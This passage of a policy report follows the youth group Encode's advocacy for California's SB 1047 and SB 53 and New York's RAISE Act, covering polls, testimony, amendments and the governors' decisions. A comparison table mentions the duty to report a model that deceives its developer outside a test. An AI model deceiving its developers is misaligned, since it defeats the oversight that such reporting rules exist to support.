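|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | Californians | Requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks | Center for AI Safety |
| At least 80% | California voters, August 2024 | Liability for a catastrophe if the developer had not taken proper safety measures | A group sympathetic to the bill |
| 80% | Americans, September 2024 | Newsom signing the bill | A group sympathetic to the bill |
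| 62% | Californians, September 2024 | The bill, in a poll that tested opposing arguments | A sympathetic pollster working with an opponent |

The gap between 77% and 62% does not show that support fell, because the two polls asked different things. The lower figure is more useful for judging public opinion, since an opponent helped shape the arguments that voters heard, and it is still a clear majority. All of these results depended on how the pollster described a long, technical bill to people who had probably not followed it closely, and Gandhi's letter gave no indication of this.

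The sponsors overstated the poll result further in their veto release, which listed "77% of California voters" as coalition members alongside trade unions and the National Organization for Women, even though agreeing with a pollster's question takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

### Press work and public pressure

Encode had campaigned before SB 1047. Revanur told the Bulletin that the group began in 2020 with 20 or 30 students, most of them from her own school or others nearby, who opposed Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that assessed each defendant's risk. The students contacted voters, ran phone banks and made material explaining the issue, and voters rejected the measure by about 13 percentage points. Revanur credited the students with helping to defeat it but did not estimate how many votes they had changed.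 By the time of the interview, Encode had about 900 members in 30 countries.

In September 2024, the bill's fate depended on Newsom, who had until the end of the month to decide. Revanur and Jason George, an actor in *Grey's Anatomy*, wrote an opinion piece urging him to sign. George sat on the national board of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and had helped negotiate the AI terms in its contract. Newsom had just signed two bills protecting performers from digital imitation. Revanur and George welcomed those laws but said they did nothing about the most severe risks. Because George's union had wanted the laws, the argument was hard to dismiss as indifference to present harms.

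The piece opened with social media, a theme of Revanur's April testimony, then turned to newer evidence. OpenAI had just released a system that it rated a "medium" risk for helping people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its previous one. Because the rating was OpenAI's own, opponents could not easily dismiss it as activists' speculation. Revanur and George compared the bill to seatbelts and to the testing of electric car batteries, which can explode. They also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called the threats to leave California "theater".

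The campaign's scientific endorsements came from outside Encode. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" of AI. Gandhi cited Bengio and Hinton in his own letter and told the House Democrats to listen to them first.

The *Join the SB 1047 coalition* page of the campaign's website gave supporters the phone number of Newsom's office, the menu options to press, a suggested script and a ready-made social media post. On another page, *Help spread the word!*, the organisers asked influencers to record videos, which could be as short as 30 seconds, and offered to write the talking points.

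The sponsors said in their release on the veto that more than 4,000 supporters had called Newsom's office in September and over 7,000 had signed a petition run by Accountable Tech, a separate advocacy group. They also counted more than 100 youth leaders, 120 employees of frontier AI companies, 180 artists and 70 academic researchers among the bill's supporters. These are the campaign's own totals, and the sponsors did not say how many callers were young, how many Encode had recruited, or what the youth leaders had done beyond lending their support. Their list includes no rally, march or student walkout.

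Newsom was also hearing from opponents of the bill, including Google, Mozilla and the House Democrats. On August 27, the R Street Institute published a letter from a coalition that described itself as drawn from across the political spectrum. *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) accepted that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith, but said no amendment could fix its basic fault, that it regulated the development of models.

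### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, a day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected to basing regulation on a model's cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of where a company used its model, whether the model made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

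Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's two complaints can be reconciled, since a rule based on a model's use would cover some small models and exempt some large ones. Such a rule suits harms like biased hiring better than the ones SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous whatever use its developer intended. Newsom also didn't hold to his objection about size for long, since SB 53 kept the computing threshold.

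Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, whereas the House Democrats thought California should leave the matter to Congress. His view was close to what Gandhi had argued in August, but Wiener and others had been saying the same for months, and there is no evidence that the letter influenced him. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto but still said that AI risk "should be handled at the federal level".

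Gandhi gave Encode's response in the sponsors' joint release. He called the veto disappointing and said the bill had "energized youth leaders across the country". He warned that without safeguards AI might soon be used to shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or create biological weapons, and that young people would inherit the consequences of "what gets broken along the way". He did not address Newsom's point about smaller models or say how Encode would change the bill. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill, and that he looked forward to working with Newsom's expert group in the next session.

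## What did Encode do for SB 53, and how had its role changed?

Encode sponsored SB 53 in 2025 with Economic Security California Action, its partner from the SB 1047 campaign, and the Secure AI Project, which replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Wiener proposed three quite different versions of the bill between February and September. Encode publicly supported all three, even though the last one weakened several duties that it had praised in July.

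### A small bill in the spring

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and amended it in late February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on April 8 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute and barred developers that had spent at least $100 million training a model from punishing employees who warned of catastrophic risks. It had none of the rules on safety testing, shutdown or risky releases that had made SB 1047 contentious.

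The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a letter in which Encode, the other two sponsors and their allies made the case for the bill. They argued that AI researchers would probably be the first to know about a dangerous product, but that their contracts might stop them from telling anyone. California already protected workers who reported illegal conduct, but few laws governed AI development, so an employee who reported something dangerous but legal would have no protection. The sponsors also wanted companies to set up an anonymous internal channel for warnings, which they said OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had. In the quoted passages, the sponsors relied on employment law and did not mention young people or social media.

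Some supporters of AI safety were disappointed that the bill had no reporting or auditing requirements, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. But a small bill was easier to pass. The committee received no letters against it and approved it 13–0, and the full Senate passed it 37–0. CalChamber, the most persistent opponent of SB 1047, took no position. The senators were voting on whistleblower protection and CalCompute, since Wiener had not yet added the safety rules.

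### The governor's experts and the July amendments

Wiener was waiting for the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report on June 17. The report did not endorse a particular bill, but it recommended that companies disclose how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents, and that outsiders check their work.

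Three weeks later, Wiener added many of these ideas to SB 53. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical incidents within 15 days. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 was not based on evidence, and he would find it harder to say that about a bill drawn from his own experts' report.

Encode, which now often called itself Encode AI, welcomed the change the next day in a press release. It stressed that the bill wrote into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made (Encode AI, 2025). Revanur called the bill "a common-sense consensus on AI development", and Nathan Calvin said it showed that Californians did not have to choose between innovation and safety. A year earlier, Revanur had accused the same companies of racing ahead without regard for large risks. Encode made the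 same argument from voluntary commitments in both years, but in 2025 it used the argument to show how little the bill required of companies.

The release also said Encode had been "instrumental" in defeating a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. Encode said it had led five open letters in six weeks on behalf of more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. This work was useful for SB 53, because a federal moratorium would have left the bill with little or no effect. However, the number of signatures reflects Encode's effort and doesn't measure how much the letters influenced senators.

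The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, took up the new version on July 16. Its staff proposed several additions in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and Wiener accepted them. Developers would have to undergo yearly outside audits from 2030, report an imminent threat to the authorities within 24 hours, and disclose whether they could shut down a model. Companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue would be exempt.

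Encode had no main witness that day. The two supporters with speaking time were Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, who talked about CalCompute, and Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose startup Writely became Google Docs. Newman told the committee that he had never seen a technology that its own builders understood so poorly. Calvin spoke later, giving only his name and saying that Encode was a co-sponsor and supported the bill.

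Nobody mentioned young advocates at the July hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. Wiener made the comparison with social media himself, telling the vice chair, Diane Dixon, that children had suffered because legislators did nothing about it for years. He also said that people on both sides had misdescribed SB 1047, and that some supporters had credited it with things it did not do. He named no one, but Revanur's April 2024 testimony about screen addiction and cloned voices would fit that description.

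Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, supported the new bill but told Wiener to settle his differences with the opposition and make sure Newsom could sign it. Wiener said his talks with the administration had begun and would speed up. The committee passed the bill 10–0.

### What the sponsors gave up in September

Wiener rewrote much of the bill in early September. The changes were so large that the bill had to go back to Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, where staff listed them in a second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025).

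| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue above which all duties apply | $100 million | $500 million; smaller frontier developers publish a short report |
| Theft of a model | Report any unauthorised access | Report only if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Report if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Report only if it causes death or injury |
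| Model that deceives its developer outside a test | Report | Report only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Publish | Send summaries to the state in confidence |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblowers covered | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Overridden by the state |
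| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |

The lower penalty affects only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, because staff described it as a fine on large developers. For a company just above that line, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for Google or Meta it is trivial. A company could be fined several times for breaking several rules, and a public finding that it had ignored its own safety framework might hurt it more than the fines. Even so, the sponsors had given up most of the financial threat. CalChamber still called the fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days for companies to correct mistakes.

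The narrower definition of an incident matters more if the purpose of reporting is early warning. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has in effect stolen the model. The July text would have required a company to report such a theft within 15 days, but the September text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, by which time a warning may come too late. CalChamber had asked in July for simpler and narrower definitions, and a state office that received a report of every minor breach might struggle to spot the serious ones. The bill kept one early-warning requirement. Developers must still report a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody has been hurt.

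The change on internal use covers models that a company uses for its own work but has not released. Committee staff noted that the most serious risks might appear well before release. Large developers must now send summaries of their assessments of the risks from this use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so neither journalists nor Encode can obtain them. The exemption protects information that could help a hacker, and the reports give the state more information than it had before. CalChamber thought the requirement went too far, objecting to the quarterly schedule and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal the reports.

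SB 53 preempts local rules, so cities and counties cannot regulate frontier models themselves. Encode had spent the early summer fighting a federal plan to preempt state laws. Supporting SB 53 was compatible with that fight, because the federal plan would have blocked state laws without replacing them with any safety rules, while SB 53 sets rules for the whole state. But Encode had accepted that one set of rules can be worth the loss of others, an argument the technology industry also makes for a single federal law.

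Not all the changes favoured companies. The casualty threshold fell by half. Frontier developers below the revenue line, whom the July text would have left out, must now report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and any limits on its use.

### The whistleblower clause

In the spring, the whistleblower clause was central to the bill. By September it covered only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who worked on something else and noticed a danger, or an outside contractor hired to test a model, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

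Two groups that had supported an earlier draft regretted this change. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, that the final protection was too narrow, and The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, also found the change concerning. Sunny Gandhi, still Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the narrower clause, saying that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly against the companies. Encode wanted to protect the public, he said, but "we also take seriously the concerns of a lot of the frontier labs". He meant their fear of losing trade secrets and of whistleblowers dragging them into disputes.

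The bill had already dealt with much of that fear. It protected people who went to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not people who leaked to the press or a rival. The law also exempts whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. Gandhi's point is stronger on lawsuits, since employees who claim retaliation can sue the company, and protecting more workers could lead to more cases. That is a reason to limit how many people are covered, but not a reason to exclude contractors who test models for safety in particular.

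By the committee staff's account, SB 53 protects employees who warn of a danger before it causes harm. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Critics overstated their case on this point. Rosenberg said that whistleblowers would need a "crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage, and the Public Press reported that the law did not protect people who spoke up before harm occurred. Employees can also report a company that breaks the law's disclosure rules. Warnings about danger are protected only if the danger is very large and the employee has a job that the law covers.

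### Who shaped the final text

Encode gave the clearest public account of where the September changes came from. Johnson's CalMatters guide to the bill, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, reported that Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. On September 11, Encode's witness told legislators about negotiations with the administration and other interested parties. Wiener said the same day that he had worked intensively with the administration.

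These statements agree, and Wiener had a good reason to consult the governor, who had vetoed his previous bill after the Legislature could no longer amend it. But Encode and Wiener were both trying to get SB 53 signed, so it helped them if legislators believed that Newsom had already given his input, and if Newsom would find it awkward to veto a text his staff had worked on. Encode also did not say which changes the governor's office had asked for.

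The Public Press tried to find out who was involved in the late amendments. Wiener said soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released groups' letters to other committees but no communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption. Wiener's office acknowledged talks with TechNet, a technology trade group, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". It is therefore unclear whether Encode proposed, resisted or simply accepted the cut in the penalty. Gandhi's defence of the whistleblower clause is the best evidence that the group was comfortable with at least one of the concessions.

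### Anthropic and the wider coalition

On September 8, three days after the new text appeared, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because precise testing rules could quickly go out of date. He thought the new bill could go further, but he liked its focus on disclosure and its lighter treatment of small companies.

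Anthropic also gave a commercial reason for supporting the bill in its letter to the Legislature. It argued that the bill would make official what it and several competitors already did, and that without such a law companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with one another. Encode had made the same point in July, when it said that the bill would "level the playing field". The argument is plausible, and it suited Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. For a governor worried about innovation, the endorsement was evidence that a frontier developer could accept the bill, but it was also a sign that the bill asked for little that Anthropic was not already doing.

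No other frontier developer followed. OpenAI, which subpoenaed Encode that year, opposed the bill and argued for a national policy. When Dixon asked why the large platforms had not taken positions, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

The list of supporters grew from 16 names in April to 56 in September, including trade unions, parents' groups, the University of California and several youth organisations, such as the Young People's Alliance and the Youth Power Project. Staff listed Encode three times under different versions of its name, so the true total was at most 54. They also warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions since the latest amendments. Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network were still on the list.

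### Encode's testimony and the signing

Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, was its main witness at the September 11 hearing. According to CalMatters' transcript, he described Encode as a "youth led advocacy organization" founded in California. He said he had come to Sacramento a couple of weeks earlier with 20 high school and college students to tell legislators how urgently they wanted a law. He said the students supported the technology but feared it was following the same path as unregulated social media.

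Billen spent the rest of his two minutes on policy, saying that SB 53 would be the first legislation to hold companies to their safety promises. New York's legislators had already passed the RAISE Act, as Bauer-Kahan had pointed out in July, but Hochul had not yet signed it. Billen credited experts, industry and academics with building a consensus. He said the latest amendments had addressed "good faith concerns about large developers", added duties for small developers and brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations.

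That description was only partly fair. The working group had warned that a threshold based on a company's size could miss small firms with powerful models, and the new duties for small developers partly addressed that concern. But the group had also favoured independent evaluation, and the amendments removed the audits. According to the Public Press, its report had also recommended whistleblower protection for contractors. Billen did not mention these changes or the lower penalty.

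No legislator asked him a question or mentioned the students. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber thanked Wiener for his work and briefly stated her remaining objections. Three other trade associations agreed with her in a sentence or two. The committee passed the bill 12–1. The Assembly then passed it 59–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The Assembly figure replaces the provisional count of 45–7 that Senate staff had recorded. The Senate had passed the spring version 37–0, which suggests that the safety rules, even in their weakened form, lost the bill some support.

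Senator Scott Wiener's office then collected endorsements in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* to encourage Newsom to sign. The office quoted eight supporters, most of them academics and technology executives. It named Encode as a sponsor but quoted nobody from the group.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a boost for both public safety and innovation. Gandhi similarly told Fortune (2025) that it was "a notable win for California and the AI industry as a whole", and he praised its flexible framework in Tech Policy Press.

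A few weeks before the veto, Gandhi's *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt* (2024) attacked the claim that regulation harms innovation. After the veto, he spoke of energized youth leaders and of a generation that would inherit the damage. He could now argue that the industry would gain from regulation, a position consistent with his earlier view but much friendlier to the companies. In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Olle thanked Encode and the Secure AI Project and said the power of AI should benefit everyone and "not just a handful of tech corporations and their investors". Her statement was closer in tone to the 2024 campaign than Gandhi's was.

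### From young witness to policy staff

Calvin's move to Encode is the clearest sign of how the group had changed. In April 2024 he testified beside Revanur for another sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. By July 2025 he was Encode's vice president of state affairs and general counsel, so Encode no longer needed another sponsor's lawyer to explain the bill.

Encode had at least three vice presidents by then: Calvin, Billen and Gandhi. The press contact on its July release had an email address at the Glen Echo Group, an outside communications firm. Billen also spoke for Encode after the signing, in an episode of TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast, "California just drew the blueprint for AI safety regulation with SB 53", where he explained the law and why it had succeeded when SB 1047 had failed.

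This had begun before SB 53. Gandhi already had his title in 2024, when he testified on SB 1047, and according to the Los Angeles Times, Encode hired a lobbyist that year. The change in 2025 was that Revanur no longer testified, according to her CalMatters profile. SB 53 also went through two Senate committees and the Assembly Judiciary Committee, so another young member may have spoken at one of those.

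Nobody at Encode has publicly explained the choice of witnesses, but there are several possible reasons for the change. In 2024, the sponsors needed to persuade the public and the governor that the danger was real, and a 19-year-old founder could attract attention that a lawyer could not. Newsom accepted in his veto message that the risks deserved action, so the 2025 argument was mostly about thresholds, definitions and penalties, where policy staff were more useful. Each side also had only two main witnesses, and Wiener may have preferred an entrepreneur like Newman to answer the charge that the bill would hurt innovation.

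Having professional staff did not make Encode any less youth-led. Revanur, then about 20, was still president, and staff with professional titles may also have been young. But young people's role in the campaign had changed. In 2024, a young founder made the argument herself in testimony. In 2025, students lobbied legislators as a group in late August, and a vice president told the committee about their visit two weeks later, after the governor's office and the companies had helped settle the text.

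## What did youth groups do for New York's RAISE Act?

Youth groups backed the RAISE Act, but there is little public record of what they did for it, much less than for either California bill. Encode is the only youth-founded group that clearly supported it, and the most specific evidence of its work is a statement it gave to a trade publication when the Legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Two students published an opinion article that December, five days before Governor Hochul signed the bill. The largest documented appeal in the final weeks before she signed came from parents.

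The two states' procedures explain some of the difference. California's committee staff publish the names of a bill's supporters, so anyone can see that the Young People's Alliance and the Youth Power Project backed SB 53. New York's nearest equivalent is the bill jacket, and the RAISE Act's jacket may well hold memos from youth groups. It is the best place to look for their names and dates. Lobby days and phone campaigns are harder to trace unless the organisers publish totals, as the sponsors of SB 1047 did with their 4,000 calls to Newsom. No youth group seems to have published a total for New York.

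### The Legislature's vote in June 2025

After the vote, Accountable Tech (2025), which had also run the petition for SB 1047, announced that it and "youth activists from across the country" had supported the bill. It did not name or count the activists or describe what they had done. The announcement's wording suggests that many of them lived outside New York and so could not vote for the legislators or the governor they hoped to persuade.

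Encode fits the description because it was a national group that publicly supported the bill. There is no similar evidence that Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition that campaigns for safer social media, supported it, though the coalition would have been a natural ally. Accountable Tech may have had the coalition in mind but did not name it. The Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, also did not name the coalition when it listed supporters' work after the signing.

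Encode's statement came from Adam Billen, who would testify for SB 53 three months later. Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that Billen thought the bill would stop policymakers from repeating their failure to act on social media. Billen said the Legislature had committed itself to protecting New Yorkers from AI harms "rather than waiting until they're already here". Revanur and Gandhi had made the same comparison to social media in Sacramento, but as members of the generation that grew up with it. In the remarks Andrews quoted, Billen spoke about New Yorkers in general and did not mention young people.

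The bill's opponents objected to acting early. The AI Alliance Association, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told legislative leaders that no developer could foresee every harm its products might cause, and predicted that companies would keep advanced models out of New York. But the bill did not require perfect foresight. A company had to describe "reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, according to *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 report in the AI policy publication Transformer. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the state's attorney general interpreted "reasonable". Billen's statement gave a reason to legislate early but did not address how much a company would have to do to comply, which was also in dispute.

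Encode now claims on its website to have "helped pass" the RAISE Act. It is more specific about some of its other campaigns, saying that it "formally sponsored" SB 53, built the coalition against federal limits on state AI laws, and filed a legal brief about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. For New York it mentions no letter, meeting or event. The claim is plausible, because Encode had experienced policy staff and a public position on the bill, but it doesn't show how much the group helped.

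Encode was also busy elsewhere. When New York voted on the RAISE Act, Encode was organising open letters to Congress against a proposed ten-year federal block on state AI laws. That campaign may have been its most valuable work for New York, because the block threatened the RAISE Act too. Encode then spent the summer on SB 53. Distance may also have mattered. By mid-2026, Encode listed ten team members, with seven in Washington, two in California and one in Boston. Its team in 2025 may have been different, but there is no sign of a New York office.

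By then the group had also changed how it described itself. In *TIME*, a 2025 press release about a complaint against the companion chatbot Replika, Encode called itself "America's leading youth voice" for bipartisan AI policy. On its 2026 homepage it is "a small advocacy team". Revanur is still its president, but Encode's part in the New York campaign looks more like the work of a policy organisation founded by young people than a youth campaign.

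### The wait for Hochul's decision

Once the Legislature had voted, Hochul could largely choose when to decide. A New York governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, but Andrews explains that the ten days start only after she asks for the bill. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* noted that her decision could come as late as New Year's Eve and predicted a "tsunami" of lobbying like the one over SB 1047. She did not receive the bill until December. Supporters therefore had to keep up pressure for six months without knowing when she would decide, which is easier for an organisation with paid staff than for students.

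Transformer found in state records that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025. The group also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times from late June. Some of its Facebook ads offered viewers a form letter to send to the governor, much as the SB 1047 campaign had given supporters a script for calling Newsom. One of its lobbying contracts provided for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and community outreach, which youth groups normally do with volunteers.

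In October, Transformer described the bill's supporters as labour groups, startups, investors and prominent AI experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, and did not mention youth groups. This is weak evidence that youth groups were inactive, because a one-sentence summary leaves out many supporters, but they evidently did not stand out to a reporter following the bill closely.

Unions were easier to notice than youth groups. The Public Employees Federation (PEF), which represents state workers, published an opinion article on its website that compared the bill to building codes and to inspections for asbestos and lead. The writers argued from workplace safety, where a union has obvious standing, and did not need the comparison with social media.

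The signers of a November 17 coalition letter made the same comparison, writing that the bill would provide "the basic protections that we failed to enact" when social media first appeared. They wrote that leaving social media unregulated for more than a decade had caused young people grave harms. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) quoted the letter in a press release after the bill was signed and said it had co-signed the letter, but did not name the other signers. Youth groups may have been among them, though the "we" in the quoted passage refers to adults who had failed to protect young people.

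### Hochul's proposal to replace the bill

In the second week of December, Hochul no longer seemed likely to veto the bill, but she wanted to replace nearly all of it. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul had proposed replacing the whole text with SB 53's, with minimal changes. Lapowsky cited two anonymous sources who had seen the governor's edits. Axios gave a similar account in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing a person familiar with the negotiations. The sources for both reports probably disliked the proposal, but the deal that followed supports their description of it.

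| | Bill as passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Deal at the signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the duty to report begins | Demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of harm | Only once an incident has definitely happened | Reasonable belief that an incident has happened |
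| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change from computing costs to revenue would exempt from the main duties a company that had built a powerful model but had little income. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. Hochul's text also dropped the clause on models trained with the help of larger ones. Legislators had written that clause partly with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that "they just let China off the hook".

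One source saw little difference between signing the proposal and vetoing the bill, because SB 53 already bound the large developers and a copy in New York would mainly let that state's attorney general punish them too. Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul had gone further than the local technology lobby, Tech:NYC, which had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Lapowsky.

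The proposal put Encode in an awkward position because the group had sponsored SB 53 and Gandhi had publicly defended one of the concessions in its final text. If Encode had called Hochul's version too weak, she could have replied that it was Encode's own bill. Encode could have answered, as one of the anonymous sources argued, that the California law "was always meant to be a floor" for other states to build on. There is no public sign that Encode made this argument or endorsed the rewrite, though it may have lobbied Hochul's staff in private. The dispute showed a drawback of compromise that nobody had raised at the California hearings, since Hochul took the terms SB 53's sponsors had accepted in September as her opening offer in December.

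Legislative leaders won back some of what Hochul had cut. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the two sides first seemed stalemated, with the governor treating her text as a final offer. The leaders then recovered the 72-hour deadline and obtained the new oversight office. They also got safety plans to describe "in detail" how developers will "handle" risks, replacing "approach", the wording in Hochul's text. They did not recover the ban on unsafe releases or the test based on computing costs.

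One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that a super PAC's advertising against Bores had scared Hochul. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations had no effect on the governor's decisions.

### The parents' letter and the students' article

On December 12, more than 150 New York parents wrote to Hochul. The Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether Action, a family advocacy group, organised the letter. The parents urged her to sign the bill "as passed by the New York State Legislature", so they plainly opposed a rewrite, although they did not mention her proposal. Some wrote that they had lost children to the harms of AI chatbots and social media. Most signed with a first name, an initial and a town, with towns ranging from Potsdam, near the Canadian border, to Brooklyn.

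The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published the letter in full, and it has some of the same weaknesses as Revanur's first statement to the California Senate. The parents gave "an AI model that encourages self-harm in minors" as an example of a catastrophic failure that would keep a company from releasing a model. But the bill's ban applied only to critical harm, and a chatbot's harm to one child, or several, would fall far below that threshold. The parents made a stronger point when they wrote that a company could discover an extreme danger and keep it secret, since the bill's reporting rules addressed that problem.

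Another passage may have weakened their case against the rewrite. They told Hochul that the bill, like SB 53, relied on transparency "rather than prescriptive mandates". They meant to reassure her, but this also made it easier to argue that little would be lost by replacing the bill's text with SB 53's. A few lines earlier, they had described the main difference between the two, the RAISE Act's duty to hold back a dangerous model until the company had fixed it. They also assured her that the bill would create no new bureaucracy, but a new state office became one of the legislators' main gains in the final deal.

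Two days later, *The Buffalo News* published an opinion article by Matthew Steves and Kate Francke, "Students face rules. Why don't AI companies?" They asked Hochul to hold the companies to the same standards of accountability as students. They also argued that New York had to lead while Washington stalled, as Revanur had said of California. Their comparison with school rules was new, and only students could make it about themselves. It also matched the RAISE Act more closely than the comparison with social media did, because the act largely required companies to write down rules and follow them.

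It is less clear that Steves and Francke opposed the rewrite. In *ICYMI* (2025), a press release of December 15, the Tech Oversight Project announced that parents and young people wanted Hochul to sign the law and not water it down. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, said both groups wanted the bill "as passed by the legislature". The parents had written exactly that. But in the passage quoted from the students, they asked Hochul only to "sign the RAISE Act", which she could do with or without changes. The release did not connect the students to Encode or any other organisation.

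The parents were more visible than the students. The Verge, a national technology news site, covered the parents' letter on the day they sent it (Field, 2025, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*), while the students had one article in a regional newspaper. After the signing, the Tech Oversight Project credited "parents across New York" with helping to get the bill enacted. Its summary of the campaign listed the parents' letter and the November coalition letter but not the students' article. The Tech Oversight Project had helped organise the parents' letter, so it had an interest in giving parents the credit.

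Several things probably explain the difference. The parents had two established organisations behind them and a simple number for headlines. They wrote in the week that news of Hochul's rewrite came out, so reporters already had a reason to cover the bill. As constituents from across the state, they were harder for a governor seeking re-election to ignore than activists "from across the country". Bereaved parents could also describe a harm that had already happened, whereas the young advocates had mostly spoken about harms their generation might inherit.

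Hochul's office was already using language that suited the parents. Devoe told Lapowsky that the state's AI laws would protect "children, families, and consumers". Parents could easily speak for their families in those terms. But the phrase presents young people mainly as needing protection, which leaves little room for young adults with their own views on how the state should regulate AI companies. This may have made the parents' appeal more useful to the bill's supporters, even though both groups wanted the governor to sign.

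### Encode after the signing

Hochul signed the act on December 19, and groups on both sides welcomed the result. Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California's law a positive step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The Tech Oversight Project called the law a key victory over the technology industry, although the parents it had helped to organise had asked for the unamended bill. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, published in the New York Law Journal, the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) judged that the law went no further in substance than California's SB 53. Their judgement is fair about the ban and the size of the fines, but it undervalues the shorter deadline and the new office.

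Encode does not appear to have published a statement on the signing or on the chapter amendments, which legislators introduced on January 6, 2026 and Hochul signed on March 27. It may have commented only on social media or in private. Campaigners had less reason to speak about the amendments, because the governor and legislative leaders had settled the main terms in December.

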